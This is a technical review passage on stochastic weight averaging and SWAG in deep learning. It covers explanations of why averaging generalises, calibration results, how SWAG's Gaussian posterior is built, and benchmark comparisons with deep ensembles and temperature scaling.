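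A run whose learning rate fell linearly from λ to λ/k would finish at the same weights if each batch produced the same gradient in both runs. By a similar argument, averaging two iterates k steps apart is equivalent to halving the learning rate over those k steps.

Gradients change during training, but less than one might expect. Sandler and colleagues followed the gradient of one fixed batch through 1,000 training steps of a 34-layer residual network on ImageNet. Its length changed by less than 5%, and the cosine of its angle to the original direction generally stayed above 0.5. Networks trained with the predicted schedules matched the validation accuracy of the corresponding averages. The two-point average and the run at half the learning rate also had similar losses, even though they ended at different weights.

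Under this account, SWA seems to be a substitute for lowering the learning rate, but the smaller gain over ordinary training remains unexplained. Sandler and colleagues studied the training loss and left open how it relates to performance on new data.

Izmailov and colleagues attributed that gain to flatness. In their plots, the test error surface had a similar shape to the training loss surface but was shifted from it. Such a shift should raise the error less for a solution in the middle of a wide, flat region than for one near a steep edge. When they moved away from the SWA and ordinary solutions in ten random directions, the error rose more slowly around SWA. On the line between the two solutions, the ordinary one lay near a steep rise in training loss, while SWA lay in a flatter part of the same basin. SWA's training loss was slightly higher, but its test error was about 1.5 percentage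 points lower.

*Asymmetric Valleys* (2019) explains why an average would move towards the flat side of a valley. The gradient is smaller there, so SGD takes more steps to come back. Suppose a one-dimensional valley has a curvature of 1 to the right of its minimum and 0.01 to the left. With constant gradient noise and small steps, SGD spends about 91% of its time on the left, and the average lies there too.

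Suppose that the test loss has the same shape but is shifted one unit left or right with equal probability. At the minimum of the training loss, the expected test loss is 0.253. Moving one unit to the left raises the training loss by 0.005 but lowers the expected test loss to 0.010. Izmailov and colleagues found the same pattern, with a slightly worse fit to the training data and better results on new data.

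### Objections to flatness

Flatness depends on how the network's weights are scaled. Dinh, Pascanu and colleagues (2017), in *Sharp Minima Can Generalize For Deep Nets*, showed that networks with rectifier units can be made arbitrarily sharper without changing any prediction, and therefore without generalizing any worse. A rectifier passes positive signals and sets negative ones to zero, so multiplying its incoming weights by 10 and dividing its outgoing weights by 10 leaves the output unchanged. This rescaling raises the curvature with respect to the outgoing weights 100-fold.

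This is a strong objection to treating a curvature figure as a cause of good generalisation. It is less damaging to a comparison between SWA and ordinary training from the same checkpoint, since the two networks probably have similar scaling. But even where scaling is not the issue, a flat solution may generalise badly. *Sharpness Minimization Algorithms Do Not Only Minimize Sharpness To Achieve Better Generalization* (Wen, Li and Ma, 2023) examines two-layer rectifier networks and identifies one setting in which flatness provably implies generalisation, and others in which some of the flattest solutions generalise badly. Methods that seek flat solutions still succeed in some of those latter settings, though they fail in others, so they must be doing something besides reducing sharpness.

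In *When Do Flat Minima Optimizers Work?*, Kaddour, Liu and colleagues (2022) compared SWA with sharpness-aware minimisation (SAM), which explicitly looks for flat regions. Before each step, SAM finds the small change to the weights that raises the loss the most, then uses the gradient at the changed weights. This roughly doubles the computation per step. The researchers measured flatness by the largest eigenvalue of the Hessian, taking the median over batches of training data. A lower value means a flatter solution.

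| | Ordinary training | SWA | SAM | Average of SAM iterates |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wide residual network, CIFAR-100 | 673 | 265 | 237 | 117 |
| Graph network, summarising Python code | 16.65 | 16.79 | 11.31 | 9.96 |

For the image network, SWA reduced the sharpest curvature by about 60% and improved accuracy. For the graph network, it left that curvature unchanged but still improved the test score by about 0.8 points. Flatness can still explain this improvement under another measure, because the ordinary solution was closer to a steep rise in loss on the line between the two solutions, but the conclusion then depends on which measure is used. In experiments on adapting to new kinds of data, *SWAD* (2021) reports that SWA's solutions were flatter than SAM's, the opposite of the ranking Kaddour and colleagues found.

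The benefits also vary by task. Kaddour and colleagues tested SWA across 42 tasks. It beat the baseline in 10 of 12 experiments on graphs but gave a clear improvement in only one of ten on language, and it slightly reduced the accuracy of a vision transformer on both CIFAR datasets. They concluded that SWA does not work well with transformers. The schedule may be part of the reason, because they averaged the baseline's own iterates without first raising the learning rate. If the rate had already fallen, there was little noise for averaging to remove.

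They also examined a protein function prediction task on which SWA did noticeably worse than ordinary training. On the line between the two solutions, the locations of the lowest training loss and the lowest test loss were unrelated, so moving to a flatter part of the training loss gave no reason to expect better predictions. The dispute continued into 2025. *A Function-Centric Perspective on Flat and Sharp Minima* (2025) finds a strong basis for favouring flat minima in deep learning, but also gives synthetic tasks on which both sharp and flat models generalise perfectly.

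The noise and flatness explanations can both be true. Noise moves the SGD iterate around a centre, so the loss at many nearby points affects it. SGD therefore behaves somewhat as if it were minimising a smoothed loss, in which narrow dips and steep edges count for less. *Why is parameter averaging beneficial in SGD?* (2023) analyses averaging in these terms. The high learning rate determines the region where SGD settles, and averaging then removes the noise that the high rate caused.

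Morales-Brotons and colleagues found good evidence that the learning rate matters by training on a version of the CIFAR-100 photographs with about 40% of the labels wrong. The EMA reached 65.15% accuracy at a learning rate of about 0.4, but dropped to 55.5%, the level of ordinary training, by the end of the run. The network had memorised the wrong labels as the rate fell, and further experiments indicated that the falling rate caused this, not the longer training. Averaging helped because it produced an accurate network while the rate was still too high for memorisation.

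This interpretation also fits *When, Where and Why to Average Weights?* (2025), which found that averaging improves generalisation only slightly once the learning rate follows a decay schedule. Flatness may still contribute to SWA's advantage, but the evidence for noise reduction is more direct.

### The calibration of a single averaged network

The next table gives the NLL and expected calibration error (ECE) that Maddox and colleagues reported for SWA and ordinary training in their 2019 work on SWAG. Lower scores are better. The networks in the last three rows were trained on CIFAR-10 and tested on STL-10, which has similar classes but different photographs.

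| | NLL, ordinary | NLL, SWA | ECE, ordinary | ECE, SWA | ECE, SWA with temperature scaling |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-100, VGG-16 | 1.731 | 1.278 | 0.187 | 0.151 | 0.029 |
| CIFAR-100, ResNet-164 | 0.947 | 0.737 | 0.101 | 0.070 | 0.018 |
| CIFAR-100, WideResNet | 0.796 | 0.668 | 0.048 | 0.068 | 0.022 |
| ImageNet, DenseNet-161 | 0.909 | 0.866 | 0.055 | 0.051 | 0.019 |
| ImageNet, ResNet-152 | 0.872 | 0.868 | 0.048 | 0.061 | 0.018 |
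| STL-10, VGG-16 | 1.653 | 1.399 | 0.215 | 0.208 | 0.209 |
| STL-10, ResNet-164 | 1.479 | 1.355 | 0.176 | 0.174 | 0.165 |
| STL-10, WideResNet | 1.131 | 1.005 | 0.156 | 0.141 | 0.137 |

SWA also improved both scores for all three networks on CIFAR-10 itself. Altogether, it lowered the NLL in all 11 comparisons and the ECE in nine. The two exceptions were large networks that were already fairly well calibrated. For ResNet-152, accuracy rose by half a percentage point but the NLL barely changed, presumably because the worse calibration offset most of the benefit.

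Temperature scaling brought the ECE on familiar data, CIFAR-100 and ImageNet, below 0.03, a much larger improvement than SWA made. Neither method helped much on STL-10. Some of the remaining error was unavoidable, since one of the ten STL-10 classes is monkeys and CIFAR-10 contains none. But a well-calibrated network would give low probabilities to all its classes when shown a monkey, and these networks evidently did not do so often enough.

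Another test by Maddox and colleagues was less favourable to SWA. They trained a wide residual network on five of the CIFAR-10 classes and showed it test images from all ten. Ideally, its predictions would have much higher entropy on the five unfamiliar classes. They measured the separation between the entropy distributions for familiar and unfamiliar classes by a symmetrised KL divergence, where higher is better, and obtained 3.14 for ordinary training and 1.68 for SWA. The test used one network and one choice of classes, the results have no error bars, and the measure is sensitive to nearly empty bins. Still, it suggests that a method that improves the NLL on familiar images may not be better at recognising unfamiliar ones.

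Morales-Brotons and colleagues later found that an EMA had a lower ECE than ordinary training on all five network and dataset pairs they tested. The largest improvement was for VGG-16 on CIFAR-100, where ECE fell from 20.57% to 8.12%. The smallest was for a wide residual network, where it fell only from 6.38% to 6.20%. After temperature scaling, the EMA was better on four of the five. However, they stopped the EMA at the epoch with the lowest validation loss and trained the baseline to the end. Validation loss penalises overconfidence, so the choice of epoch may account for part of the improvement.

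They suggested that the EMA is better calibrated because it combines many diverse solutions. That can't be the whole explanation, since averaging the weights cancels the first-order differences between those solutions. An explanation at least as likely is that the averaged network had memorised less of its training data, as it had in the experiment with wrong labels.

Averaging also made separate training runs agree more. Two ordinary 18-layer networks gave different labels to 18.84% of the CIFAR-100 test images, but two EMAs differed on only 11.69%. This helps anyone who needs predictions to stay consistent when one model replaces another. It also suggests that some of the disagreement between ordinary networks comes from how they finish training. Someone with only one averaged network cannot observe the disagreement that remains.

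### Why the centre can be overconfident

A network can be near the centre of a flat region and still give probabilities that are too extreme. The logistic loss has a curvature of p(1 − p) with respect to the logit, which is 0.105 at a logit of 2, 0.0066 at 5 and 0.00005 at 10. Training that raises the logits of correctly classified examples therefore flattens the loss around them, whether or not the added confidence is justified.

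*Does Flatness imply Generalization for Logistic Loss in Univariate Two-Layer ReLU Network?* (2025) shows how to construct an arbitrarily flat and overconfident network for any choice of training labels, even meaningless ones. In the paper's experiments, gradient descent with a constant step size did not converge to such networks, especially with many training examples. The construction therefore shows that a flat solution can be overconfident, but not that SWA usually finds one.

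The second-order terms can add to the overconfidence. In the two-weight model, if both members favour "yes", the probability at their mean logit is higher than the mean of their probabilities, because the logistic function flattens as it approaches 1. That is why the averaged network gave 0.881 and the ensemble 0.877 when the second weights were 0.3 and −0.3. In a deep network this is only a tendency, because its logits are not linear in the weights.

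The more serious problem is the width of the region. In the two-weight model, even the exact centre of the posterior gives 0.881 on (1, 1), where the Bayesian model average gives 0.717. A better estimate of the centre would not narrow that gap, because it depends entirely on how far the plausible weights extend around the centre.

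## Putting a spread back around the average (2019 onward)

SWAG tries to recover this missing spread from the checkpoints that SWA averages. Maddox and colleagues kept SWA's average as the centre of a Gaussian and used the checkpoints' scatter around it to set the covariance. The user then draws networks from this distribution and averages their predictions.

### Fitting a Gaussian to the checkpoints

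Like SWA, SWAG starts from a trained network and continues SGD at a constant learning rate. After each epoch it updates three records:

- the running mean of the weights, w̄, which ends up as the SWA average
- the running mean of the square of each weight
- the deviation matrix D̂, whose columns are the K most recent differences between the current weights and the running mean

The final mean is unknown until the run ends, so each deviation uses the mean at that point. The mean of the squares gives a variance for each weight:

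Σ_diag = diag(mean of w² − w̄²)

A simpler version, SWAG-diagonal, stops here and treats the weights as independent. The full method also uses the deviation matrix, which records which weights moved together:

Σ_low-rank = D̂D̂ᵀ / (K − 1)

This matrix has low rank because it has variance in at most K directions. SWAG's approximation to the posterior is

Normal(w̄, ½(Σ_diag + Σ_low-rank))

Both matrices contain the variance of each weight, so the factor of one half avoids counting it twice. The factor also halves the correlations between weights. Suppose two weights each have variance 1 and always move together. The checkpoints then have a variance of 2 along the direction in which both weights rise and 0 along the direction in which one rises as the other falls, while SWAG gives 1.5 and 0.5. In a network with millions of weights, the diagonal part spreads its variance over so many directions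 that it adds almost nothing to any one of them, so SWAG keeps only about half of the checkpoints' variance along the main directions in which they differed.

The full covariance matrix would be far too large to store, but sampling doesn't require it:

w̃ = w̄ + (1/√2) Σ_diag^½ z₁ + (1/√(2(K − 1))) D̂ z₂

Here z₁ contains one standard normal random number for each weight, and z₂ contains K of them. The prediction is the mean over S sampled networks:

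p(y | x, D) ≈ (1/S) Σ p(y | x, w̃ₛ)

For image classification, Maddox and colleagues used K = 20 and S = 30. On CIFAR they trained for 300 epochs and collected weights after epoch 160. The mean and the individual variances therefore came from about 140 checkpoints, and the correlations from the last 20.

### The cost of sampling

With K = 20 and 30 samples, SWAG stores 22 vectors the size of the model and runs 30 networks on every input, whereas a deep ensemble of five stores and runs only five networks. SWAG saves compute in training, where it needs one run instead of five.

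Batch normalisation adds computation because each sampled network needs its own statistics, and the NLL was significantly worse without them. On ImageNet, Maddox and colleagues computed these statistics from a random tenth of the training data for each sample, so 30 samples required the equivalent of three full passes through the data.

Fewer samples may be enough, since about three matched SWA's NLL for a wide residual network on CIFAR-100, although accuracy needed about 30 to stabilize. Maddox and colleagues recommended SWAG when training time is limited but prediction time is not, such as when analyzing large medical images.

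### Results on images and text

For the 164-layer residual network on CIFAR-100, one SWAG run had an NLL of 0.6595, which was better than an ensemble of three independently trained networks (0.6922) but worse than an ensemble of five (0.6478). Averaging the predictions of three SWAG runs gave 0.6178.

The three independent networks were more accurate than SWAG (82.1% versus 79.9%), so their higher NLL must reflect poorly calibrated probabilities. Temperature scaling lowered the NLL of a single SWA network to 0.677, below that of the three independent networks without scaling, so SWAG's lead in NLL may come more from calibration than from its samples.

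The next table compares the NLL of SWAG and temperature scaling. The networks in the last three rows were trained on CIFAR-10 and tested on STL-10.

| | SWA | SWA with temperature scaling | SWAG-diagonal | SWAG |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, VGG-16 | 0.262 | 0.248 | 0.220 | 0.202 |
| CIFAR-10, ResNet-164 | 0.145 | 0.135 | 0.125 | 0.123 |
| CIFAR-10, WideResNet | 0.108 | 0.106 | 0.108 | 0.112 |
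| CIFAR-100, VGG-16 | 1.278 | 1.039 | 1.016 | 0.948 |
| CIFAR-100, ResNet-164 | 0.737 | 0.677 | 0.684 | 0.660 |
| CIFAR-100, WideResNet | 0.668 | 0.613 | 0.615 | 0.608 |
| ImageNet, DenseNet-161 | 0.866 | 0.836 | 0.856 | 0.830 |
| ImageNet, ResNet-152 | 0.868 | 0.823 | 0.858 | 0.821 |
| STL-10, VGG-16 | 1.399 | 1.408 | 1.226 | 1.140 |
| STL-10, ResNet-164 | 1.355 | 1.223 | 1.070 | 0.971 |
| STL-10, WideResNet | 1.005 | 0.971 | 0.934 | 0.871 |

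SWAG had the lowest NLL in ten of the eleven rows. Its accuracy stayed within half a percentage point of SWA's, so the gains came almost entirely from better probabilities. On CIFAR-100 and ImageNet, temperature scaling achieved between 73% and 96% of SWAG's improvement over SWA while running one network instead of 30. On CIFAR-10, temperature scaling achieved a smaller share of the improvement for two networks and beat SWAG for the third.

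The results on STL-10 are the best evidence for SWAG. Temperature scaling achieved at most about a third of SWAG's improvement there, and for VGG-16 it made the NLL slightly worse. SWAG was also well calibrated on CIFAR-10, with an ECE below 0.02 for all three networks, so it must have softened its predictions more on STL-10's unfamiliar photographs than on CIFAR-10's familiar ones. Its ECE on STL-10 was still between 0.10 and 0.15, better than SWA's 0.14 to 0.21 but far from good.

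In four of six comparisons on CIFAR, SWAG also had a lower NLL than an ensemble of the checkpoints it was fitted to. For the wide residual network on CIFAR-100, SWAG's NLL was 0.608 and the ensemble's was 0.766. This is surprising for an approximation, but the halved covariance is a plausible explanation. Along the main directions in which the checkpoints differ, SWAG's samples stay closer than the checkpoints do to the good network at the centre. Most of the samples' remaining variation is in random directions that probably have little effect on the loss.

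The test with five familiar and five unfamiliar CIFAR-10 classes gave a weaker result. SWAG's separation score was 3.31, so sampling made up for what averaging had lost. But that is just 0.17 higher than the score for the last iterate of ordinary training, a difference too small to show an advantage when it comes from a single network. SWAG-diagonal scored only 2.27.

Maddox and colleagues also trained a recurrent language model for 500 epochs, then used another 100 to fit SWAG. They measured perplexity, which is e raised to the NLL per word. On the Penn Treebank test set, perplexity was 58.8 for an earlier averaging method, 56.7 for SWA and 56.26 for SWAG. On WikiText-2, the figures were 65.6, 65.0 and 64.1. SWAG lowered the NLL relative to SWA by 0.008 and 0.014 nats per word, which is a small improvement given that it requires running 30 networks.

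Mitros and Mac Namee (2019), in *On the Validity of Bayesian Neural Networks for Uncertainty Estimation*, tested SWAG on three networks, each with three image datasets. SWAG had a lower ECE than ordinary training in eight of the nine combinations. The exception was a 164-layer residual network on CIFAR-10, where the ECE rose from 0.031 to 0.049. Monte Carlo dropout, which randomly switches off parts of one network at prediction time, was better calibrated than SWAG for VGG-16 on all three datasets.

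### Unexplored directions and an arbitrary width

To see whether SWAG's Gaussian resembles the posterior, Maddox and colleagues plotted the training loss along the main directions of its covariance. The low-loss region was wider in directions where the checkpoints had spread further. SWAG-diagonal had almost no variance in these directions, which shows why the correlations between weights matter.

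But the run had already explored these directions. In a network with a million weights, 20 deviations cover on average only 0.002% of the squared length of a random direction. Maddox and colleagues expected SWAG to underestimate the variance in such directions. They also expected the true posterior to be far from Gaussian, with connected regions of good solutions separated by regions of almost zero probability.

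In the two-weight model, SWAG would give the second weight a variance of zero, although that weight's posterior is as wide as its prior. *Dangers of Bayesian Model Averaging under Covariate Shift* (2021) similarly points out that, in real networks, weight decay pushes weight combinations towards zero if the training data leave them undetermined. These combinations have nearly stopped varying by the late iterates that SWAG uses, so SWAG probably assigns them very little variance.

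Even in the explored directions, the width of the distribution depends on the learning rate, which Maddox and colleagues advised tuning on held-out data. This weakens one of their arguments for SWAG, that unlike temperature scaling, it needs no validation set.

The width can be badly wrong in practice. In *Calibrating Scientific Foundation Models with Inference-Time Stochastic Attention*, Yadav, Adebiyi and Zhang (2026) applied SWAG to ClimaX, a weather model with 108 million weights, and drew 19 samples for each three-day forecast. They measured calibration by ranking the observed value among the samples. In a calibrated forecast, every rank is equally likely, and their score measures how far the ranks depart from that, so lower is better.

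SWAG scored 0.2253, almost the same as the 0.225 it would have scored if all 19 samples were identical and the observed value fell above and below them equally often. Its forecasts were accurate, but by this measure its samples were about as informative as copies of one forecast. Multiplying the samples' deviations from their mean by a constant fitted on held-out data improved the score to 0.068, so the spread had a somewhat useful shape but was much too small.

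Yadav and colleagues also found that preparing SWAG took 28.6 hours on one graphics processor. Their own method, which adds randomness inside the network's attention layers, took three minutes and scored 0.047 without rescaling.

With very little data, the distribution can instead be too wide. According to *Unstable Rankings in Bayesian Deep Learning Evaluation* (2026), noisy gradients can make the weights wander rather than settle near a minimum, which inflates SWAG's variance. Between 58% and 88% of SWAG runs succeeded with 30 training examples, depending on the dataset, and at least 92% succeeded with 100. The paper's main results for SWAG exclude the failed runs, so they are probably better than a user with a small dataset should expect.

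### Language understanding and adapters

Talman, Celikkanat and colleagues (2023), in *Uncertainty-Aware Natural Language Inference with Stochastic Weight Averaging*, used SWAG to judge whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it or does neither. They fine-tuned RoBERTa, a pretrained language model, and averaged the predictions of 20 models sampled with SWAG. On the SNLI dataset, accuracy was 90.80% for ordinary fine-tuning, 91.47% for SWA and 91.59% for SWAG. On the two MNLI test sets, SWAG's lead over SWA was also less than 0.2 percentage points. When they trained on one dataset and tested on another, neither method was consistently better.

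Several people had labelled each test example, and they often disagreed, so Talman and colleagues also compared the predicted probabilities with the distribution of human labels. On SNLI, the cross-entropy between the two was 0.83 for ordinary fine-tuning, 0.75 for SWA and 0.69 for SWAG. SWAG had the lowest value in all six comparisons, including those across datasets.

This result is useful, but it may not depend on SWAG representing uncertainty about the weights. Many of the human disagreements come from ambiguous sentences, which more training data would not make clearer. Any method that reduces a model's overconfidence might improve the match with the human labels, and the comparison did not include temperature scaling, which is one such method.

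Larger language models make SWAG's storage a problem. A model with 7 billion weights takes up 14 GB at 16 bits per weight, so 22 copies would need 308 GB. Onal, Flöge and colleagues (2024), in *Gaussian Stochastic Weight Averaging for Bayesian Low-Rank Adaptation of Large Language Models*, avoided this by applying SWAG only to adapters. Low-rank adaptation (LoRA) freezes each original weight matrix W and trains two thin matrices, A and B, whose product is added to it:

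W + AB

If W has 4,096 rows and 4,096 columns and the adapter has rank 8, A and B together contain 65,536 weights, compared with 16.8 million in W.

They fine-tuned LLaMA-2-7B on multiple-choice questions and drew 15 samples from SWAG. The first four rows of the table give the NLL on the dataset used for fine-tuning. The last four give the area under the ROC curve (AUROC) for separating unfamiliar questions from familiar ones by the entropy of the predictions. The AUROC is the probability that a random unfamiliar question has higher entropy than a random familiar one, so 0.5 is no better than chance.

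| | Ordinary fine-tuning | SWA | SWAG | Five separately trained adapters |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| NLL, OpenBookQA | 0.68 | 1.00 | 0.60 | 0.68 |
| NLL, CommonsenseQA | 0.69 | 0.89 | 0.79 | 0.65 |
| NLL, ARC Easy | 0.68 | 1.06 | 0.62 | 0.67 |
| NLL, ARC Challenge | 1.14 | 1.87 | 1.12 | 1.08 |
| AUROC, ARC Easy | 0.78 | 0.73 | 0.72 | 0.94 |
| AUROC, ARC Challenge | 0.81 | 0.76 | 0.75 | 0.90 |
| AUROC, law questions | 0.92 | 0.84 | 0.84 | 0.97 |
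| AUROC, computer science questions | 0.89 | 0.80 | 0.81 | 0.86 |

SWA raised accuracy on the four fine-tuning datasets by 0.8 to 5.7 percentage points but made the NLL much worse, so the averaged adapter was badly overconfident. Sampling from SWAG reversed most of the rise in NLL, and on three of the datasets brought it below that of ordinary fine-tuning, but it did not improve accuracy further. Onal and colleagues concluded that SWAG's accuracy came from the averaging and its calibration from the sampling.

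SWAG was worse than ordinary fine-tuning at recognising each of the four kinds of unfamiliar question. When Onal and colleagues dropped the disagreement term and scored questions only by the samples' mean entropy, SWAG's AUROC rose by 0.03 or 0.04 on every set, so the disagreement between its samples was making detection worse. The five separately trained adapters did better than ordinary fine-tuning on three of the four sets, even though their accuracy and NLL were almost the same as its own on most of the fine-tuning datasets.

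Later work made the adapters even smaller. *Minimal Ranks, Maximum Confidence* (2025) describes B-LoRA-XS, which freezes A and B as well and trains only a small square matrix between them, with 64 weights at rank 8. The method fits a SWAG-style covariance to these matrices. With far fewer parameters, it matched the accuracy and calibration of SWAG on ordinary adapters.

*Bayesian Fine-tuning in Projected Subspaces* (2026) varied the number of deviations used for the covariance. SWAG on ordinary adapters got worse with fewer deviations, whereas B-LoRA-XS was best calibrated with only two or five. This may be because a few deviations cover much more of B-LoRA-XS's smaller space. But its frozen matrices rule out most changes to the model, so good coverage of the remaining space doesn't mean good coverage of the posterior over all the weights.

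### Scientific models

In *Assessments of epistemic uncertainty using Gaussian stochastic weight averaging for fluid-flow regression*, Morimoto, Fukami and colleagues (2021) used SWAG to put uncertainty intervals around fluid flows reconstructed from a few sensors. They trained each network with the Adam optimiser, then switched to constant-rate SGD to collect the weights. They found the intervals physically interpretable. However, their version sampled every weight independently, so it left out the correlations between weights that distinguish SWAG from SWAG-diagonal.

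Villarraga and Daziano (2025), in *Bayesian Deep Learning for Discrete Choice*, wanted intervals for quantities such as the value that travellers place on saving time. They considered SWAG but chose SGLD, partly because SWAG requires sampling from a high-dimensional Gaussian. This is a weak objection on computational grounds, because the form of SWAG's covariance lets it sample with little computation. They did not run SWAG, so their results are not evidence for or against it.

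Willow, Park and colleagues (2025) tested SWAG on a harder problem in *Bayesian E(3)-Equivariant Interatomic Potential with Iterative Restratification of Many-body Message Passing*. Interatomic potentials predict the energy of an arrangement of atoms and the forces on them, replacing slow quantum calculations. A simulation can easily reach arrangements unlike any in the training data, so a potential needs a way to estimate when its predictions are unreliable.

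The researchers trained their networks on 48,000 arrangements of liquid boron nitride and tested them on 6,000 liquid and 5,000 solid ones. On the liquid, SWAG was well calibrated, with an energy calibration error of 0.02, but a single network that predicted its own error bars already had an error of 0.01. On the solid, SWAG's typical energy error was about 36 times as large as on the liquid, and its error bars were far too narrow.

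When Willow and colleagues used the predicted uncertainty to tell solid from liquid, SWAG had an AUROC of 0.58, which they called reasonable, and the single network had 0.54, which they called a catastrophic failure. A deep ensemble of ten networks scored 1.00. So did IVON, a method that learns a distribution over the weights during training, but its energy predictions were less accurate than SWAG's on both liquid and solid.

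## Tests against independent runs and against the full posterior (2019 to 2024)

On the boron nitride task, ten independent networks distinguished solid from liquid perfectly, while SWAG did little better than chance. Fort and colleagues had already found a likely cause in 2019. They compared how much predictions differ among networks from one run with how much they differ among networks from separate random starts.

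### Far apart in weights, close in predictions

The comparison used the cosine of the angle between two networks' weight vectors, which is 1 when they point the same way and 0 when they are at right angles. It also used the share of test images that the two networks label differently. Most of the experiments used three convolutional networks for CIFAR-10, with accuracies of 64%, 71% and 90%.

Checkpoints from one run had similar weights and predicted similar labels. Networks from different random starts had weight vectors nearly at right angles, and their predicted labels differed much more than those of checkpoints from one run. The difference in labels is stronger evidence that the networks behave differently, because reordering a network's hidden units changes its weights without changing any prediction.

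Fort and colleagues then took a finished network and sampled others around it in four ways:

- They moved away from its weights in random directions.
- They applied Monte Carlo dropout.
- They drew every weight independently from a Gaussian fitted to recent iterates, much as SWAG-diagonal does.
- They drew from a low-rank Gaussian along the main directions in which recent iterates had varied, which resembles the other half of SWAG's covariance.

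Some samples were far from the original network in weight space but made similar predictions. None of the four methods produced predictions like those of a network trained from another random start.

A network can also disagree with another simply by being worse, so the researchers compared disagreement at a given accuracy. Suppose two networks have accuracies a and b on a problem with C classes. If their labels are uncorrelated, they differ on a share of the images equal to

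a(1 − b) + b(1 − a) + (1 − a)(1 − b)(C − 2)/(C − 1)

Two ten-class networks with 90% accuracy would disagree on 18.9% of the images if their errors were uncorrelated. If the second network instead copies the first one's labels and changes 5.6% of them at random, its accuracy falls from 90% to 85%, because most of the changes turn a right label into a wrong one. Samples from around a single run became less accurate as they became more diverse, in roughly this way. Independent networks disagreed more without being less accurate, although they disagreed less than networks with uncorrelated errors would. Their advantage was larger on harder datasets and with more powerful networks.

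In a separate test, changing the random start and changing the order of the training data both made networks disagree, but the random start had the larger effect. The effect of data order was greater at high learning rates, where gradient noise moves the weights further.

Fort and colleagues also tested the cyclical sampler of Zhang and colleagues, which adds noise to a snapshot schedule. They ran it for three cycles with an 18-layer residual network. On both CIFAR datasets, networks from different cycles still disagreed less than networks from different random starts.

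### Disagreement on corrupted and unfamiliar images

The next table shows how much five networks trained on CIFAR-10 disagreed about SVHN, which contains photographs of house numbers. None of the ten CIFAR-10 labels is right for these images, so high disagreement is desirable. The measure is the Jensen-Shannon divergence, which Fort and colleagues define as the disagreement term of the entropy split, summed over the members instead of averaged.

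| Source of the five networks | Divergence | Share of the independent figure |
|---|---|---|
| Independent random starts | 0.384 | 100% |
| Random directions around one network | 0.155 | 40% |
| Checkpoints of one run | 0.153 | 40% |
| Low-rank Gaussian | 0.087 | 23% |
| Diagonal Gaussian | 0.034 | 9% |

Fitting a Gaussian to the iterates therefore lost a good part of the disagreement among the checkpoints. SWAG would probably lose more, since it also halves the checkpoints' variance along their main directions. Some of the disagreement measured among the checkpoints may come from unfinished training.

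The researchers also compared how much sampling around one network and ensembling independent networks each improve predictions. With the 71% network, they tried a single model, ten samples from around it, an ensemble of random starts, and an ensemble in which every member supplied ten samples. Sampling and ensembling both helped, but ensembling helped more, and combining the two helped most. The same pattern held on corrupted versions of the CIFAR-10 test images, where independent networks disagreed more than samples did, by a wider margin than on clean images. On ImageNet, sampling and weight averaging helped less when the individual networks had converged to better solutions.

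Ovadia, Nado and colleagues (2019), in *Can You Trust Your Model's Uncertainty?*, tested calibration under such changes more widely. They compared single networks, temperature scaling, dropout, variational inference and ensembles of ten networks, but did not test SWAG or snapshot ensembles. Variational inference learns a distribution over the weights during training, usually an independent Gaussian for each weight. They distorted CIFAR-10 and ImageNet images in 16 ways, such as blurring, at five levels of intensity.

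Accuracy and calibration got worse for every method as the distortion increased. Ensembles had the highest accuracy throughout and the best calibration when the distortion was strong. Five members gave most of the benefit, although using up to 50 still helped. To test whether the ensembles did better only because they were bigger, the researchers doubled the number of filters in the single networks. This improved neither accuracy nor calibration under medium or strong distortion.

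Temperature scaling worked well on undistorted images, but its calibration error rose considerably as the distortion increased. In predicting ad clicks, it gave a worse Brier score (the squared error of the predicted probabilities) than leaving the predictions unscaled once the data had changed. So a temperature fitted to familiar data can't be relied on for different data, as the STL-10 results for SWA also suggested.

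Other methods beat ensembles in some tests. Variational inference did best on shifted images of handwritten digits, although it had the lowest accuracy on the ordinary test set and was hard to get working on larger problems. Dropout had a better Brier score than the ensemble on the advertising data when more than 60% of the categorical features were scrambled.

### Rescaling every method before comparing

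On familiar data, where temperature scaling does work, Ashukha and colleagues showed that it can change how ensembles rank by NLL. They argued that NLLs are comparable only after each method's temperature has been tuned separately. They split the test set in half, fitted the temperature on one half, scored the other and swapped. The result, averaged over five random splits, is the calibrated NLL. Its correlation with accuracy was above 0.95, so it still depends on how many answers a method gets right as well as on how well it expresses uncertainty.

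To make the scores easier to interpret, they introduced the deep ensemble equivalent, the number of independent networks an ensemble would need to reach the same calibrated NLL. The table gives this number for SWAG and snapshot ensembles with 10 and 100 members.

| | SWAG, 10 | SWAG, 100 | Snapshots, 10 | Snapshots, 100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, VGG-16 | 2.9 | 4.6 | 4.7 | 33.8 |
| CIFAR-10, ResNet-110 | 1.5 | 2.0 | 2.0 | 32.6 |
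| CIFAR-10, ResNet-164 | 1.9 | 2.7 | 2.3 | 17.2 |
| CIFAR-10, WideResNet | 2.5 | 3.3 | 2.5 | 100.0 |
| CIFAR-100, VGG-16 | 3.4 | 5.9 | 5.4 | 26.8 |
| CIFAR-100, ResNet-110 | 2.2 | 3.6 | 1.9 | 6.2 |
| CIFAR-100, ResNet-164 | 2.6 | 3.8 | 1.9 | 6.3 |
| CIFAR-100, WideResNet | 4.2 | 6.0 | 4.2 | 20.0 |

A hundred SWAG samples performed as well as two to six independent networks, and fast geometric ensembles of the same size matched between 2.9 and 9.5. Snapshot ensembles kept improving for longer, but each snapshot took another 40 epochs of training, so a hundred required 4,000 epochs. On CIFAR-100 with ResNet-110, the hundred snapshots matched 6.2 independent networks, which would have needed only about 1,900 epochs. With the same network on CIFAR-10, they matched 32.6 independent networks, which would have needed about 9,800 epochs. The score of 100 for the wide residual network is suspicious,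 and Ashukha and colleagues thought the independent networks there might have been undertrained.

Snapshots, fast geometric ensembles and the cyclical sampler needed a half to a fifth as many training epochs as independent networks to reach the same score, averaged over the CIFAR experiments, but up to 25 times as much computation at prediction time. On ImageNet, 50 snapshots were equivalent to 4.2 independent networks and 50 members of a fast geometric ensemble to only 1.5, though the snapshot schedule was probably badly tuned.

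These results somewhat weaken the original case for SWAG. Maddox and colleagues found that one SWAG run with 30 samples had a lower NLL than three independent 164-layer networks on CIFAR-100, but they had not rescaled either method. After rescaling, Ashukha and colleagues found that SWAG was equivalent to 2.6 such networks with 10 samples and 3.6 with 50, so with 30 it was probably about equal to three.

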